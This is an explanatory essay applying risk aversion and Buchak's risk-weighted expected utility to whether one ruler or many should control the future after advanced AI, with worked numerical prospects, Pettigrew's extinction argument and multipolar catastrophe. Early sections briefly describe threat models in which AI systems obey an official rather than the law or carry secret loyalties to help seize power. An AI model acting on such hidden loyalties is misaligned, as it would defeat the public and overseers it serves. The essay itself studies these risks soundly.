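# Risk Aversion and the Choice of Who Controls the Future

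## The choice between concentrated and broad control, and how to compare risky options

A risk-averse chooser accepts a lower average result in exchange for a narrower range of possible results, as people do when they buy insurance. Philosophers have asked whether this attitude also has a place in moral decisions that affect everyone, such as who should direct humanity's long-term future. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could allow a single person or a small group to settle that future alone, and a lone ruler might use the power very well or very badly. Sharing the power among many people with different values seems to make either extreme less likely, which gives a cautious chooser some reason to prefer sharing. This reason is not decisive, because shared power can lead to its own disasters and "caution" covers several attitudes that can lead to opposite choices.

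### What it means to control the future

A person or group controls the long-term future to the extent that they decide how most of humanity's future resources are used and later generations cannot undo their decisions. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article on priorities for people who care about the far future, uses the term "lock-in" for events that make a distribution of power, a set of values or an institution effectively permanent. Its examples include a permanent world government, rules about the legal rights of digital beings, and the division of resources in space. Under *concentrated control*, one person, or a small group acting as one, makes such decisions for everybody. Under *broad control*, many people or groups with different values share power by voting, bargaining or dividing resources.

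Control of today's world is very unequal, but still closer to broad than concentrated. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that over two billion people live in electoral democracies and no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP. This is partly because large undertakings need many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and anyone running an operation of that size has to convince the staff that the work is at least acceptable. A workforce of AI systems would remove that need. If AI also automated AI research, the first developer to achieve this might pull far ahead of its rivals.

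80,000 Hours describes several ways in which such a lead could turn into control. An official might command military AI systems that obey him rather than the law, or a company might build systems with secret loyalties and sell them to a government. A country or firm might also outgrow the rest of the world, or claim resources in space before anyone else. Such control could last, because strikes and uprisings lose their force when machines do the work and the fighting, and because AI systems could go on enforcing a ruler's values after the ruler dies.

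We can only guess how likely any of this is. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous forum author nonplus (2026) estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming superintelligent AI arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that probability comes from routes involving a head of government, while routes involving only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%. The estimate combines gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings, so it is little more than evidence that one careful observer does not consider the danger remote. 80,000 Hours also gives reasons why power might stay spread out: AI may turn out less capable than its developers expect, regulation may work, and would-be rulers may fear that their own AI systems would turn on them.

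Broad control can also fail without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to look after its citizens, and competition pushes aside whoever insists on keeping humans involved. This process could end with no human or group of humans controlling anything important, which would be neither concentrated nor broad human control. Declining to concentrate power therefore does not guarantee that the public keeps it.

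Governments and companies choose between concentrated and broad control only indirectly, through smaller decisions such as whether to merge rival AI projects, who should have access to the best systems, and whose orders military AI should follow. Each of these decisions changes how likely each outcome is.

### Three pictures of broad control

It is easier to imagine what a dictator would do with the future than what a public would do. Suppose we score futures on a scale where 0 is human extinction, 100 is a *near-best future* (one that achieves most of the value that was achievable), and negative numbers are futures worse than extinction, such as ones full of suffering. Suppose also that, out of ten people, two would produce +100 as sole ruler, six would produce +10, and two would produce −30. These numbers, like all the invented numbers below, are illustrative, but the wide range has some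 support. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that a society under a permanent dictator could fall anywhere between maximally bad and maximally good, depending mainly on what the dictator wanted.

On one view, broad control averages people's values. If each of the ten directs a tenth of all resources, and value rises in proportion to resources, the two best people contribute 10 each, the six middling ones 1 each, and the two worst −3 each, for a total of 20. A compromise policy might reach the same total, but blending does not always work. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes two people who both prize worship but disagree about which god to worship, so no mixture satisfies either.

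Under majority rule, if the six middling people share the same values and outvote the rest, the future is worth +10, and the two people who would have produced something far better get nothing. Forethought raises a general version of this worry, that a majority could ban activities it cares little about but a minority values highly. Majority rule does protect against the two worst people, but only while they are a minority. If the six had been of the −30 kind, the future would have been worth −30.

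In the last picture, people divide the resources and then trade. The total can then rise above the average because different groups often want different things. Suppose most people want a comfortable and free society close to home, while a few want to create as much wellbeing as possible anywhere. Forethought imagines the majority taking the Milky Way and the minority taking the other reachable galaxies, which gives both groups nearly everything they want. The gains shrink if both groups want ever more of the same resources for incompatible uses. People who can bargain can also make threats. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless an animal lover hands over resources. If the threat is carried out, the world may be worse than if the two had never met.

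Actual proposals mix these mechanisms. *Liberalism Forever* (2026), a defence of broad control, argues that markets and democracy should govern the far future, including the settlement of space. It also claims that liberal institutions systematically discover better futures. If so, fixed pictures like these understate the value of broad control, because they take people's values as given and leave out anything a society might learn.

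### Prospects, expected value and spread

Decision theorists call a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities a *prospect*. Its *expected value* is the sum of the outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. A *risk-neutral* chooser ranks prospects by expected value alone. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a study of how attitudes to risk bear on charitable giving, compares an option that has a 99% chance of saving 10 people with one that has a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The expected numbers of lives saved are 9.9 and 12, so a risk-neutral chooser takes the second option, even though it has a 99% chance of saving nobody.

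The same arithmetic applies to political power. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with engineered weapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would entrench authoritarian rule and lower the value of the future by 5%. If surviving without the world government is worth 100, the expected values are 99 without it and 95 with it. A risk-neutral chooser would reject it, whereas someone who cared only about the probability of catastrophe would accept it.

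A *mean-preserving spread* moves probability towards the extremes without changing the expected value. For example, an even chance of 10 or 30 is a mean-preserving spread of a certain 20, and an even chance of 0 or 40 is a further spread. Picking one of the ten people above at random to rule gives a 20% chance of +100, a 60% chance of +10 and a 20% chance of −30. The expected value is 20. Dividing resources equally among them gives 20 for certain, so the random ruler is a mean-preserving spread of the equal division. Similarly, in a toy model in Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, once power already has many holders, adding more narrows the range of results without changing the expected value.

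This is the core of the cautious case for sharing power, but it assumes that one ruler has the same expected value as shared power. That may well be false, because real rulers do not come to power at random. 80,000 Hours thinks it quite likely that people willing to seize power would have other bad traits, although it allows that someone might take over reluctantly and with good intentions. If seizures of power do select for bad people, one ruler has a lower expected value as well as a wider spread of outcomes, and even a risk-neutral chooser has a reason to prefer sharing. Risk aversion affects the choice only where the expected values are close or the riskier option has the higher one.

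We can compare some prospects without taking a view about risk. One prospect *stochastically dominates* another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance for some level. An even chance of 10 or 40 dominates an even chance of 10 or 30 because both guarantee at least 10, but only the first can reach 40. Both bold and timid choosers should take the dominating prospect. A dominating prospect always has a higher expected value, so dominance never settles a choice between prospects with equal expected values.

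### Two sources of caution

Someone may turn down a fair gamble for either of two quite different reasons. One is that each extra good is worth less to her than the last. On expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, a chooser gives each outcome a number, its utility, and picks the prospect with the highest expected utility, but utility need not rise in proportion to goods. Suppose that the utility of owning galaxies is the square root of their number, so 100 galaxies have a utility of 10 and 25 have a utility of 5. A coin flip between no galaxies and 100 gives 50 on average, but its expected utility is only 5, the same as that of 25 galaxies for certain. She would therefore trade the coin flip for a guaranteed 26.

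Moral views can also have this shape. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers views on which a world's value rises with total wellbeing but never passes some upper limit. It describes a future of a hundred billion happy and free people, with little suffering and a restored natural world, and observes that a 0.1% chance of a better future, however good, does not seem to justify a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. The article finds diminishing value much less plausible for bad outcomes, since a hell ten times as large seems roughly ten times as bad. Someone who accepted both judgments would discount the brilliant ruler's achievements but not the cruel ruler's harms.

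The other reason is that she gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities warrant, even after fully accounting for diminishing returns. Expected utility theory doesn't allow this, because it weights each outcome's utility by its probability alone, regardless of how the outcome ranks against the others. The philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* does allow it, using a function that turns the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome into a decision weight.

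In the galaxies example, the two reasons lead to different preferences. Someone moved only by diminishing value is indifferent between 25 galaxies for certain and the coin flip, because the utility she might lose equals the utility she might gain. Someone with the same utilities who also gives extra weight to bad outcomes prefers the 25 galaxies.

The scale from extinction to a near-best future measures value after accounting for any diminishing returns, and the examples here treat that value as the chooser's utility. Under that assumption, anyone who follows expected utility theory is risk-neutral about the numbers on the scale. A defender of the theory could reply that an outcome's value and its utility are separate, and let utility rise more slowly as value increases. This would reproduce much cautious behaviour, but she would need a reason for it other than diminishing returns, which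 the scale already includes.

Caution also varies in what it is about. Rethink Priorities distinguishes three attitudes:

- **Avoiding the worst** means giving extra weight to the worst states the world might end up in, whoever brings them about.
- **Ambiguity aversion** is a preference for prospects whose probabilities one knows over prospects whose probabilities one does not.
- **Difference-making risk aversion** concerns one's own act, and the chance that it achieves nothing or does harm.

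These attitudes to risk can conflict sharply. In Rethink Priorities' models, projects to reduce existential risk whose effects last for 10,000 years or more stayed far ahead of the alternatives when the model gave extra weight to the worst states of the world. But in two of the three models of difference-making risk aversion, even slight aversion made the riskier of those projects worse than doing nothing. The figures depend on rough inputs about charities, but the conflict between the attitudes is not specific to charity.

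### Four illustrative prospects

The following four prospects make the choice concrete. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Prospect | Outcomes, with probabilities | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler | +100 (0.2), +10 (0.6), −30 (0.2) | 20 + 6 − 6 = 20 |
| Calm broad control | +20 (1.0) | 20 |
| Broad control with extinction risk | +25 (0.8), 0 (0.2) | 20 + 0 = 20 |
| Broad control with conflict | +50 (0.8), −100 (0.2) | 40 − 20 = 20 |

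One ruler is the random draw from the ten people, and calm broad control is the equal division among them. The other two prospects add dangers that come with having many powers. 80,000 Hours concedes that concentrated power could lower the risk of great-power war, of a race that skimps on safety, and of the misuse of biological weapons, though it warns that the struggle to gain such power could make matters worse. In broad control with extinction risk, one of these dangers could kill everyone. In broad control with conflict, peaceful trade makes the good outcome better, but there is a one in five chance of a future far worse than extinction. Forethought explains how that could happen in its essay on compromise. On many moral views, bad things weigh more than good ones, so even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could destroy most of the value of the future.

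A risk-neutral chooser is indifferent among all four prospects because she compares only their expected values, shown in the right-hand column. These are equal by design, so any preference among the prospects must come from an attitude to risk. A small change in probability can break the tie. If the probability of disaster in the conflict case rises from 0.2 to 0.25, its expected value falls from 20 to 12.5, and a risk-neutral chooser ranks it last.

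Anyone who dislikes mean-preserving spreads can already rank most of the list. Calm broad control comes first, since it has no spread. Broad control with extinction risk comes next, and two steps turn it into the one-ruler prospect. The first replaces its +25 with a one-quarter chance of +100 and a three-quarter chance of 0. The second replaces every 0 with a three-quarter chance of +10 and a one-quarter chance of −30. Neither step changes the expected value. Similar steps lead from broad control with extinction risk to broad control with conflict. So on these numbers, a chooser who dislikes spreads prefers shared power to a single ruler even when sharing carries a one in five chance of extinction, because the ruler might do something worse than extinction.

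A dislike of spreads doesn't settle the choice between one ruler and broad control with conflict, because neither prospect is a spread of the other. One ruler has the higher best outcome, and broad control with conflict has the lower worst outcome. The comparison becomes easy only if peace is worth much less. If the good outcome of the conflict prospect were +10 instead of +50, one ruler would offer the same chance of reaching +10, a better chance of reaching +100, and no chance of falling below −30. One ruler would then stochastically dominate, and no degree of caution could justify choosing broad control. At +50, the choice depends on how much extra weight the chooser gives to the worst outcomes.

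## Risk-weighted expected utility: giving more weight to the worst outcomes

One ruler and calm broad control have the same expected value, 20, so anyone who dislikes spread picks calm broad control. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility (REU) measures how strong that preference is. We can use it to work out how much a cautious chooser would give up to avoid a single ruler, which for some choosers is an alarming amount.

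### Building up from the worst outcome

We can also calculate an expected value by starting with the worst outcome, which is the least the chooser can get, and adding each further improvement multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. For a coin flip between $0 and $100, this is $0 plus 0.5 × $100, which gives the usual $50.

Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, keeps this method and changes the weights. She multiplies each improvement by r(p) instead of p, where p is the probability of getting at least that far and r is the chooser's *risk function*. The function runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never falls as p rises. If the outcomes from worst to best are u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, and P₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, P₃ of getting at least u₃, and so on, then

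REU = u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. The calculations below use r(p) = p², one of Buchak's examples, unless otherwise noted. Since 0.5² = 0.25, someone with this risk function who values every dollar equally would pay no more than $25 for the coin flip.

For the illustrative ruler drawn at random from ten people, the calculation goes like this:

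| Step | Improvement | Probability of getting that far | Weight (p²) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at the worst outcome | – | 1 | 1 | −30 |
| From −30 to +10 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.64 | +25.6 |
| From +10 to +100 | 90 | 0.2 | 0.04 | +3.6 |
| REU | | | | −0.8 |

Calm broad control has only one outcome, so its REU is 20, the same as its expected value.

With p², the REU is the value we would expect if we drew two rulers independently and kept the worse one. At least one of the two is bad 36% of the time, while both are brilliant only 4% of the time. The bad ruler therefore gets nine times the weight of the brilliant one, although they are equally likely in a single draw. To raise the gamble's REU back to 20, the brilliant rulers would have to produce a future worth 620. No ruler could do that, because 100 already represents most of the achievable value.

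How cautious someone is depends on the shape of r. A risk-averse person has a *convex* risk function, which gets steeper as the probability rises, so an extra percentage point matters most to her when she is already close to certainty. If r(p) = p^1.5, which represents less caution than p², one ruler is worth about 6.7. At the extreme, a person considers only the worst outcome and values the gamble at −30.

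### The argument for pluralism

Pluralism, in this context, is the view that power over the future should stay with many people who have different values. REU lets us state the cautious case for it as an argument with three premises:

1. Broad control has at least as high an expected value as concentrated control.
2. Its outcomes are less spread out, above all at the bottom.
3. We should be risk-averse about total value.

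If all three premises are true, we should prefer broad control. The third premise requires a convex risk function, because total value already accounts for any diminishing returns.

The conclusion is easiest to see when broad control leads to a single certain result. A convex function that runs from 0 to 1 never rises above the straight line r(p) = p. Each possible improvement under one ruler is therefore weighted by at most its probability, so the ruler's REU can't exceed his expected value. The REU of a certain result equals its expected value. If the two options have equal expected values, broad control is at least as good, and it is strictly better if the function is strictly convex.

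We need one more step when broad control is also uncertain, but less so. Suppose an even chance of 10 or 30 is spread out into an even chance of 0 or 40. The chooser's probability of getting the first ten units of value, from 0 to 10, falls from 1 to 0.5, while her probability of getting the last ten, from 30 to 40, rises from 0 to 0.5. These changes cancel in the expected value, but not in the REU. The weight on the first ten units falls from 1 to 0.25, which lowers the REU by 7.5, while the weight on the last ten rises from 0 to 0.25, which raises it by only 2.5. The REU therefore drops from 15 to 10.

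Any other convex function and any other mean-preserving spread would give the same kind of result. A spread lowers the chance of reaching some low levels of value and raises the chance of reaching some high ones by the same total amount. We are always at least as likely to reach a low level as a high one, and a convex function is steepest where probabilities are high, so the loss weighs at least as much as the gain. The argument therefore doesn't require anyone to agree on how cautious to be. If broad control differs from one ruler only by a narrower spread, mildly and extremely cautious choosers will rank the two the same way.

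That agreement depends on reading the second premise strictly. Even if broad control were less variable on the whole, someone who looks only at the worst outcome would reject it if its worst outcome were slightly worse than the worst ruler's, however unlikely that outcome was. The premise is therefore in doubt wherever sharing power could itself end in extinction or a terrible war.

The first premise also matters, though sufficiently cautious choosers can sometimes reach the same conclusion without it. Suppose a screening process replaced the two worst candidates with middling ones, leaving a 20% chance of +100 and an 80% chance of +10. The expected value of one ruler rises to 28, so a risk-neutral chooser now prefers the ruler. A chooser with r(p) = p² values the ruler at only 13.6 and still prefers the certain 20. But if r(p) = p^k, cautious choosers with k between 1 and about 1.37 would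 switch to the screened ruler.

Buchak's theory gives the third premise only limited support, because she holds that rational people can differ in their risk functions, much as they can differ in their tastes. A bold chooser whose risk function is the square root of p values the original random ruler at about 46, well above calm broad control, and on Buchak's view he makes no mistake in reasoning. The "should" in the premise therefore needs another justification, such as a duty to be careful when we choose for other people.

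### When extinction looks better than the gamble

One ruler has an REU of −0.8, which is lower than the 0 assigned to human extinction. A chooser with r(p) = p² would therefore prefer certain human extinction to rule by one of the ten people chosen at random, even though the random choice has an expected value of 20.

The closest published precedent for the argument for pluralism is the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), which reaches a conclusion of this kind. Longtermism is the view that the most urgent priorities are those that protect and improve the long-run future, and Pettigrew asks what it implies if we replace expected utility with REU. He imagines a donor who can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that works against extinction, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works for a peaceful and painless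 end to humanity. In his example, the future can go in four ways. His figures are illustrative, and the unit of value is one year of extraordinarily happy human life.

| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

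The first value comes from ten billion people living very happily for a billion years, and the last from assuming that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good. A donation to either charity changes the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other three probabilities shrink or grow in proportion. Pettigrew writes "one in ten thousand" in the text, but his table uses the smaller number.

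A risk-neutral donor should choose the Happy Future Fund. The donation adds about a billion units of expected value, because a long happy future is a hundred times more likely than a long miserable one. Using the money to save a hundred young children would add around seven thousand years of life.

Suppose r(p) = p^1.5. The long happy future, with a probability of 1 in 100,000, then gets a weight of only about 3 in 100 million. The long miserable future, with a probability of 1 in 10 million, gets a weight of about 15 in 100 million. The happy future is a hundred times more probable but has about a fifth of the weight, so making both slightly more likely now lowers the REU. On Pettigrew's figures, a donation to the Happy Future Fund lowers it by about 9 million units, and one to the Quiet End Foundation raises it by about as much. A donor with this risk function is not unusually risk-averse.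 She would take 36 units for certain over an even chance of 100 or nothing, but she would choose the gamble over 35.

Pettigrew checked how far the result depends on his numbers. It holds whatever the prior risk of extinction, even if that risk is as high as one in six, and it holds when he changes how much the donation achieves. It is more sensitive to other assumptions. If art and science multiplied the value of the long happy future by more than about two and a half, the donor with the 1.5 function would go back to the Happy Future Fund. A slightly more cautious donor, with a power of 1.6, would not do so even if they multiplied it by eight. The result also weakens if both charities spend some of the money on improving whatever future there is. It depends heavily on the probability of the miserable future, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten. If that probability were less than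 about two-fifths of Pettigrew's figure, the ranking of the donor with the 1.5 function would reverse.

Pettigrew doesn't recommend the Quiet End Foundation. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the longtermist's account of value or with consequentialism, but he is undecided himself. One could equally conclude that the risk function is wrong.

His model bears on who should control the future, because his example of how the miserable future might come about is that people are "enslaved to serve the interests of a small oligarchy". What risk aversion implies about a single ruler depends heavily on whether a bad ruler's future is worse than extinction. Suppose that the two worst people among the ten would leave a bleak but tolerable world worth 0 instead of −30. The REU of one ruler then rises from −0.8 to 10. No chooser who follows REU, however cautious, would prefer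 certain extinction, because a prospect is never worth less than its worst outcome. With r(p) = p², extinction becomes the better option only if the bad rulers' futures are worth less than about −28. With Pettigrew's milder function, the threshold is about −53.

Calm broad control beats one ruler in all of these cases, but the chance of extinction a cautious chooser would accept to get it varies. If a bad ruler's future is worth 0, she would accept up to about a 29% chance of extinction to share power and get a future worth 20 if humanity survives. If a bad ruler's future is worth −30, she would accept any chance of extinction. People who agree about the odds and are equally cautious could therefore give very different advice on how much danger to accept to avoid a dictator, because they disagree about how bad a dictatorship could get.

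### Reducing the bad outcomes directly

Kacper Kowalczyk and Nikhil Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, point out that working on the things that would make the future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, war, poverty and factory farming, is a more direct way to prevent a long miserable future than ending humanity. They add that, whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to shift a given amount of probability from miserable futures to mediocre or happy ones than to extinction. This follows from stochastic dominance, so it holds even for Pettigrew's donor.

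In the example of the ten possible rulers, suppose we can cut the chance of a bad ruler from 0.2 to 0.1. If the removed probability goes to extinction, the REU of one ruler rises from −0.8 to 4.3. If it goes to middling rulers instead, because better checks kept a cruel candidate out of office, the REU rises to 6, and no risk function would rank the first change above the second.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that anyone could hasten extinction without making misery more likely. People want children, and even Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, concedes that his plan would need everyone to comply and nobody to conceive by accident. The methods that might work, such as triggering runaway climate damage, building weapons for a great-power war or rushing towards dangerous AI, could leave survivors in a much worse world.

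This reply is a convincing answer to the practical recommendation, but it does not change the underlying comparison. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh allow that an early extinction might be better than a late one if those were our only options, and argue that they are not. Similarly, a chooser with r(p) = p² still ranks the random ruler below extinction, but she has better options than either. She could share power, so that a bad ruler could not decide everything, or she could choose rulers more carefully or limit what they can do. Anyone who argues for pluralism from risk aversion has to show that sharing power does better than these alternatives. On the illustrative numbers, sharing does better for this chooser, because one ruler is worth only 13.6 even after screening has removed every bad candidate.

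### The sure-thing principle

The main objection to REU is that it violates the *sure-thing principle*. According to this principle, if two options lead to the same result in some state of the world, that state should not affect which one we choose. For example, if two restaurants serve the same dinner on Mondays, the possibility that today is Monday is no reason to prefer one of them.

Many people break the principle when they face a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book, sets the case up with a random number between 1 and 100. With the prizes that Buchak uses, the gambles look like this:

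| Gamble | Number 1 | Numbers 2–11 | Numbers 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |

Most people offered A or B take B, the certain million. Most people offered C or D take C, because D's 11% chance of winning hardly feels better than C's 10% chance, and D's prize is much smaller. But A and B give the same result as each other for numbers 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the other eleven numbers, A gives the same result as C, and B the same as D. By the sure-thing principle, anyone who takes B should therefore take D. Expected utility theory includes this principle, so no assignment of utilities to the three prizes can make both B better than A and C better than D.

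REU can account for the popular choices of B over A and C over D. Let the utility of $1 million be 1 and that of $5 million be 2. With r(p) = p², B is worth 1 and A 0.9901, while C is worth 0.02 and D 0.0121.

Outside lotteries, it is harder to say whether this counts for or against the theory. Suppose the choice of who controls the future matters only if the number is between 1 and 11, and that otherwise events outside anyone's power settle everything. Broad control would produce +20 in each of the eleven cases where the choice matters. A talented candidate for sole ruler would produce +50 in ten of them and 0 in the other. If the future would go tolerably well in the remaining 89 cases and be worth +20, broad control has an REU of 20 and the ruler 19.9, so the cautious chooser prefers broad control. If humanity would instead die out in those 89 cases, with a value of 0, the figures are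 0.24 and 0.5, and she prefers the ruler. Her view about who should govern thus depends on what would happen in cases where the choice makes no difference. If she initially favoured broad control, she would also change her mind on learning that the number was below 12, which makes her hard to rely on over time.

A defender of expected utility can try to reconcile the popular choices in Allais's case with the principle by appealing to regret. Winning nothing may feel worse after turning down a certain million than in an ordinary lottery, which would make the $0 in A and the $0 in C different outcomes. This seems a fair description of many people's feelings, but it helps much less when the outcomes are whole futures, because the regret of a few planners adds almost nothing to the badness of extinction.

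Buchak defends the choices themselves. She argues that people who pursue a goal under uncertainty have to settle three things: how much they value each result, how likely each result is, and how far they will risk something worse for the chance of something better. Under expected utility theory, they decide the first two for themselves, but the third has the same answer for everyone. Buchak sees no reason for this. For example, people who want as much money as possible need not all maximise the average amount, since one may prefer to secure a decent minimum and another to keep a chance of a large prize.

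Buchak thinks the sure-thing principle goes wrong because it ignores how a loss ranks among a gamble's possible outcomes. In gamble A, number 1 is the only number that pays nothing, and switching it to $1 million would guarantee the chooser a million. In gamble C, number 1 is one of ninety losing numbers, and switching it would still leave the chooser very likely to get nothing. With r(p) = p², the first switch has a weight of 0.0199 and the second only 0.0021. Buchak compares this to distributing money among people. We might approve of taking $20 from the richest person to give $10 to the poorest without approving of the same transfer in the other direction.

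This doesn't require the chooser to be a pessimist. She doesn't think number 1 is more likely to come up because it would hurt her. Buchak's axioms ensure that her probabilities stay the same for every gamble, and that she values trade-offs consistently among gambles that rank the states in the same order. She may value a trade-off differently only when the order changes.

Buchak also argues that diminishing returns cannot explain ordinary caution, and cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. If someone who follows expected utility theory would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 however rich she was, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large. Hardly anyone would turn down every bet of the second kind. But Rabin's theorem and Allais's choices are evidence about how people do choose, and the argument for pluralism needs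 a claim about how we should. Buchak replies that defenders of expected utility need to give a reason why everyone should ignore the spread of possible results. Her case shows that the cautious chooser has a coherent policy, but not that the policy is the right one for decisions about everyone's future.

REU also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose the certain 20 of calm broad control was actually the average of an even chance of 0 or 40. The expected value is the same, but the REU drops to 10. Similarly, winning a million dollars could lead to many different lives, and Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg have for this kind of reason questioned whether the theory accounts for Allais's choices. Buchak (2017) takes up their challenge in *Replies to Commentators*. To apply REU consistently, we would have to treat each outcome as a complete history of the future with nothing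 left to chance. No one can list those histories, so figures such as −0.8 and 20 depend partly on how much detail we included.

The theory has an odder consequence for anyone who thinks that caution might favour extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two planets that will either both become utopias, each worth 100, with a probability of 70%, or both become dystopias, each worth −100. With r(p) = p², a single planet's future is worth −2, slightly worse than the 0 of an empty planet. Humanity can die out now and leave the other planet alone, which is worth −2. Or it can wait to see whether it can develop a technology to prevent civilisation on the other planet, which has a 50% chance of being possible, and then die out either way. Waiting can only replace the other planet's gamble with an empty planet, which the chooser prefers. Yet waiting is worth −15.5, because the possible result of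 0 takes three-quarters of the weight away from utopia but less than half of the weight away from dystopia.

The same pattern holds for the random ruler. With r(p) = p², he is worth −0.8, so the cautious chooser prefers certain extinction. But a coin flip between extinction and the random ruler is worth −3.2, so she prefers the random ruler for certain to the coin flip.

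## The danger of catastrophe among many powers, and the cautious case for one AI project

The second premise of the argument for pluralism is that outcomes vary less under broad control than under one ruler, especially among the bad outcomes. But people who share power can fight over it, and a war between groups armed with advanced AI might leave the world worse off than most dictators would. Such a war would be a *multipolar catastrophe*, a disaster that arises because several actors hold powerful AI. If such a catastrophe is likely enough or bad enough, a cautious chooser should prefer the single ruler.

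### How shared power could end in disaster

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been useful or only moderately harmful, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless we leave what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from preparing terrible crimes, and no authority can reliably settle the gravest conflicts between states. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

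One kind of black ball puts mass destruction within reach of individuals. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. No single bomb-maker could end civilisation, but among billions of people, hundreds might each destroy a city. With weapons like this, the number of people with access can matter more than their average character. If each holder of a world-ending weapon had an independent 1% chance of using it, 22 holders would create a 20% chance of disaster, and 100 holders a 63% chance.

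Ordinary motives can lead to other kinds of disaster. The Cold War became more stable once both superpowers could retaliate after a surprise attack, partly because missile submarines were hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have escaped almost unharmed, and mutual fear could have led to all-out war. Bostrom includes AI among the technologies that might recreate this problem. A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead in AI has a reason to attack before that happens.

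Fear of a rival can also make people skip safety checks. Before the first nuclear test, the Manhattan Project's scientists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it would not. Bostrom asks what the project's leaders would have done if the scientists had found a 1% chance of ignition and needed ten more years of study to be sure. The leaders would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. AI developers could face the same choice with a system they do not fully understand.

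Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, it doesn't show that broad control has the worse tail. He generally uses "devastation" to mean something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop of more than 50% in world GDP lasting over a decade. Such a disaster would be horrific, but the survivors could rebuild, and over millions of years the loss might be small. A disaster would greatly reduce the value of the long-term future only if it killed everyone or left something terrible and lasting in place.

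Many people can share control over how AI is used without each owning a copy that could design weapons. Bostrom's remedies are much better policing and effective global governance, and an elected world government could in principle provide both. To illustrate the policing, he describes a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones that AI monitors for signs of an attack. At about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of world GDP. But a dominant superpower could run the same system, and Bostrom allows that this would be enough if the only goal were to prevent devastation. He also warns that a world government is a single point of failure, because a pernicious ideology that captured it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. A public that gives up some privacy to prevent a catastrophe among many powers may therefore still end up with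 a single ruler.

### Threats that someone carries out

Most people who go to war want to win, and the suffering they cause is a by-product. But someone who makes a threat has a reason to pick whatever the victim hates most. This makes threats that are carried out a more plausible route than war to a future far worse than extinction.

In Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving the futures in which humanity survives, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill show how a small share of resources spent on harm could outweigh all the good done with the rest. Suppose groups spend 1% of all resources on carrying out the worst possible threats. If bad things and good things weigh equally, the future loses only two percentage points of its value, one for the good those resources would have done and one for the harm they do instead. If bad things weigh 100 times as much as good ones,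 the harm comes to 100 points, while the other 99% of resources can produce at most 99 points of good, so the future is worse than nothing.

We can extend the calculation to other weights. If harm weighs *w* times as much as good, threats cancel all the value of the future once they take up 1/(1 + *w*) of all resources. That share is half when *w* is 1, about 9% when *w* is 10, and about 1% when *w* is 100. With a weight of 100, a future in which 2% of resources went to such threats and the rest were used perfectly would be worth 98 − 200 = −102, about as bad as the −100 in the illustrative conflict prospect.

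A lot therefore depends on whether bad things weigh more than good ones. They do on moral views that give suffering priority over happiness. They also do if there is a limit to how good a world can be but none to how bad, and we count the good and the bad separately. Even someone who rejects both ideas might find that terrible things take far fewer resources to produce than anything good enough to make up for them. Someone who rejects all three claims can treat a small amount of executed threats as a minor loss.

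Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. Forethought points out that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. Advanced technology may also make threats more credible. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* mentions groups that modify themselves or make firm commitments so that they will produce what others detest unless they are paid.

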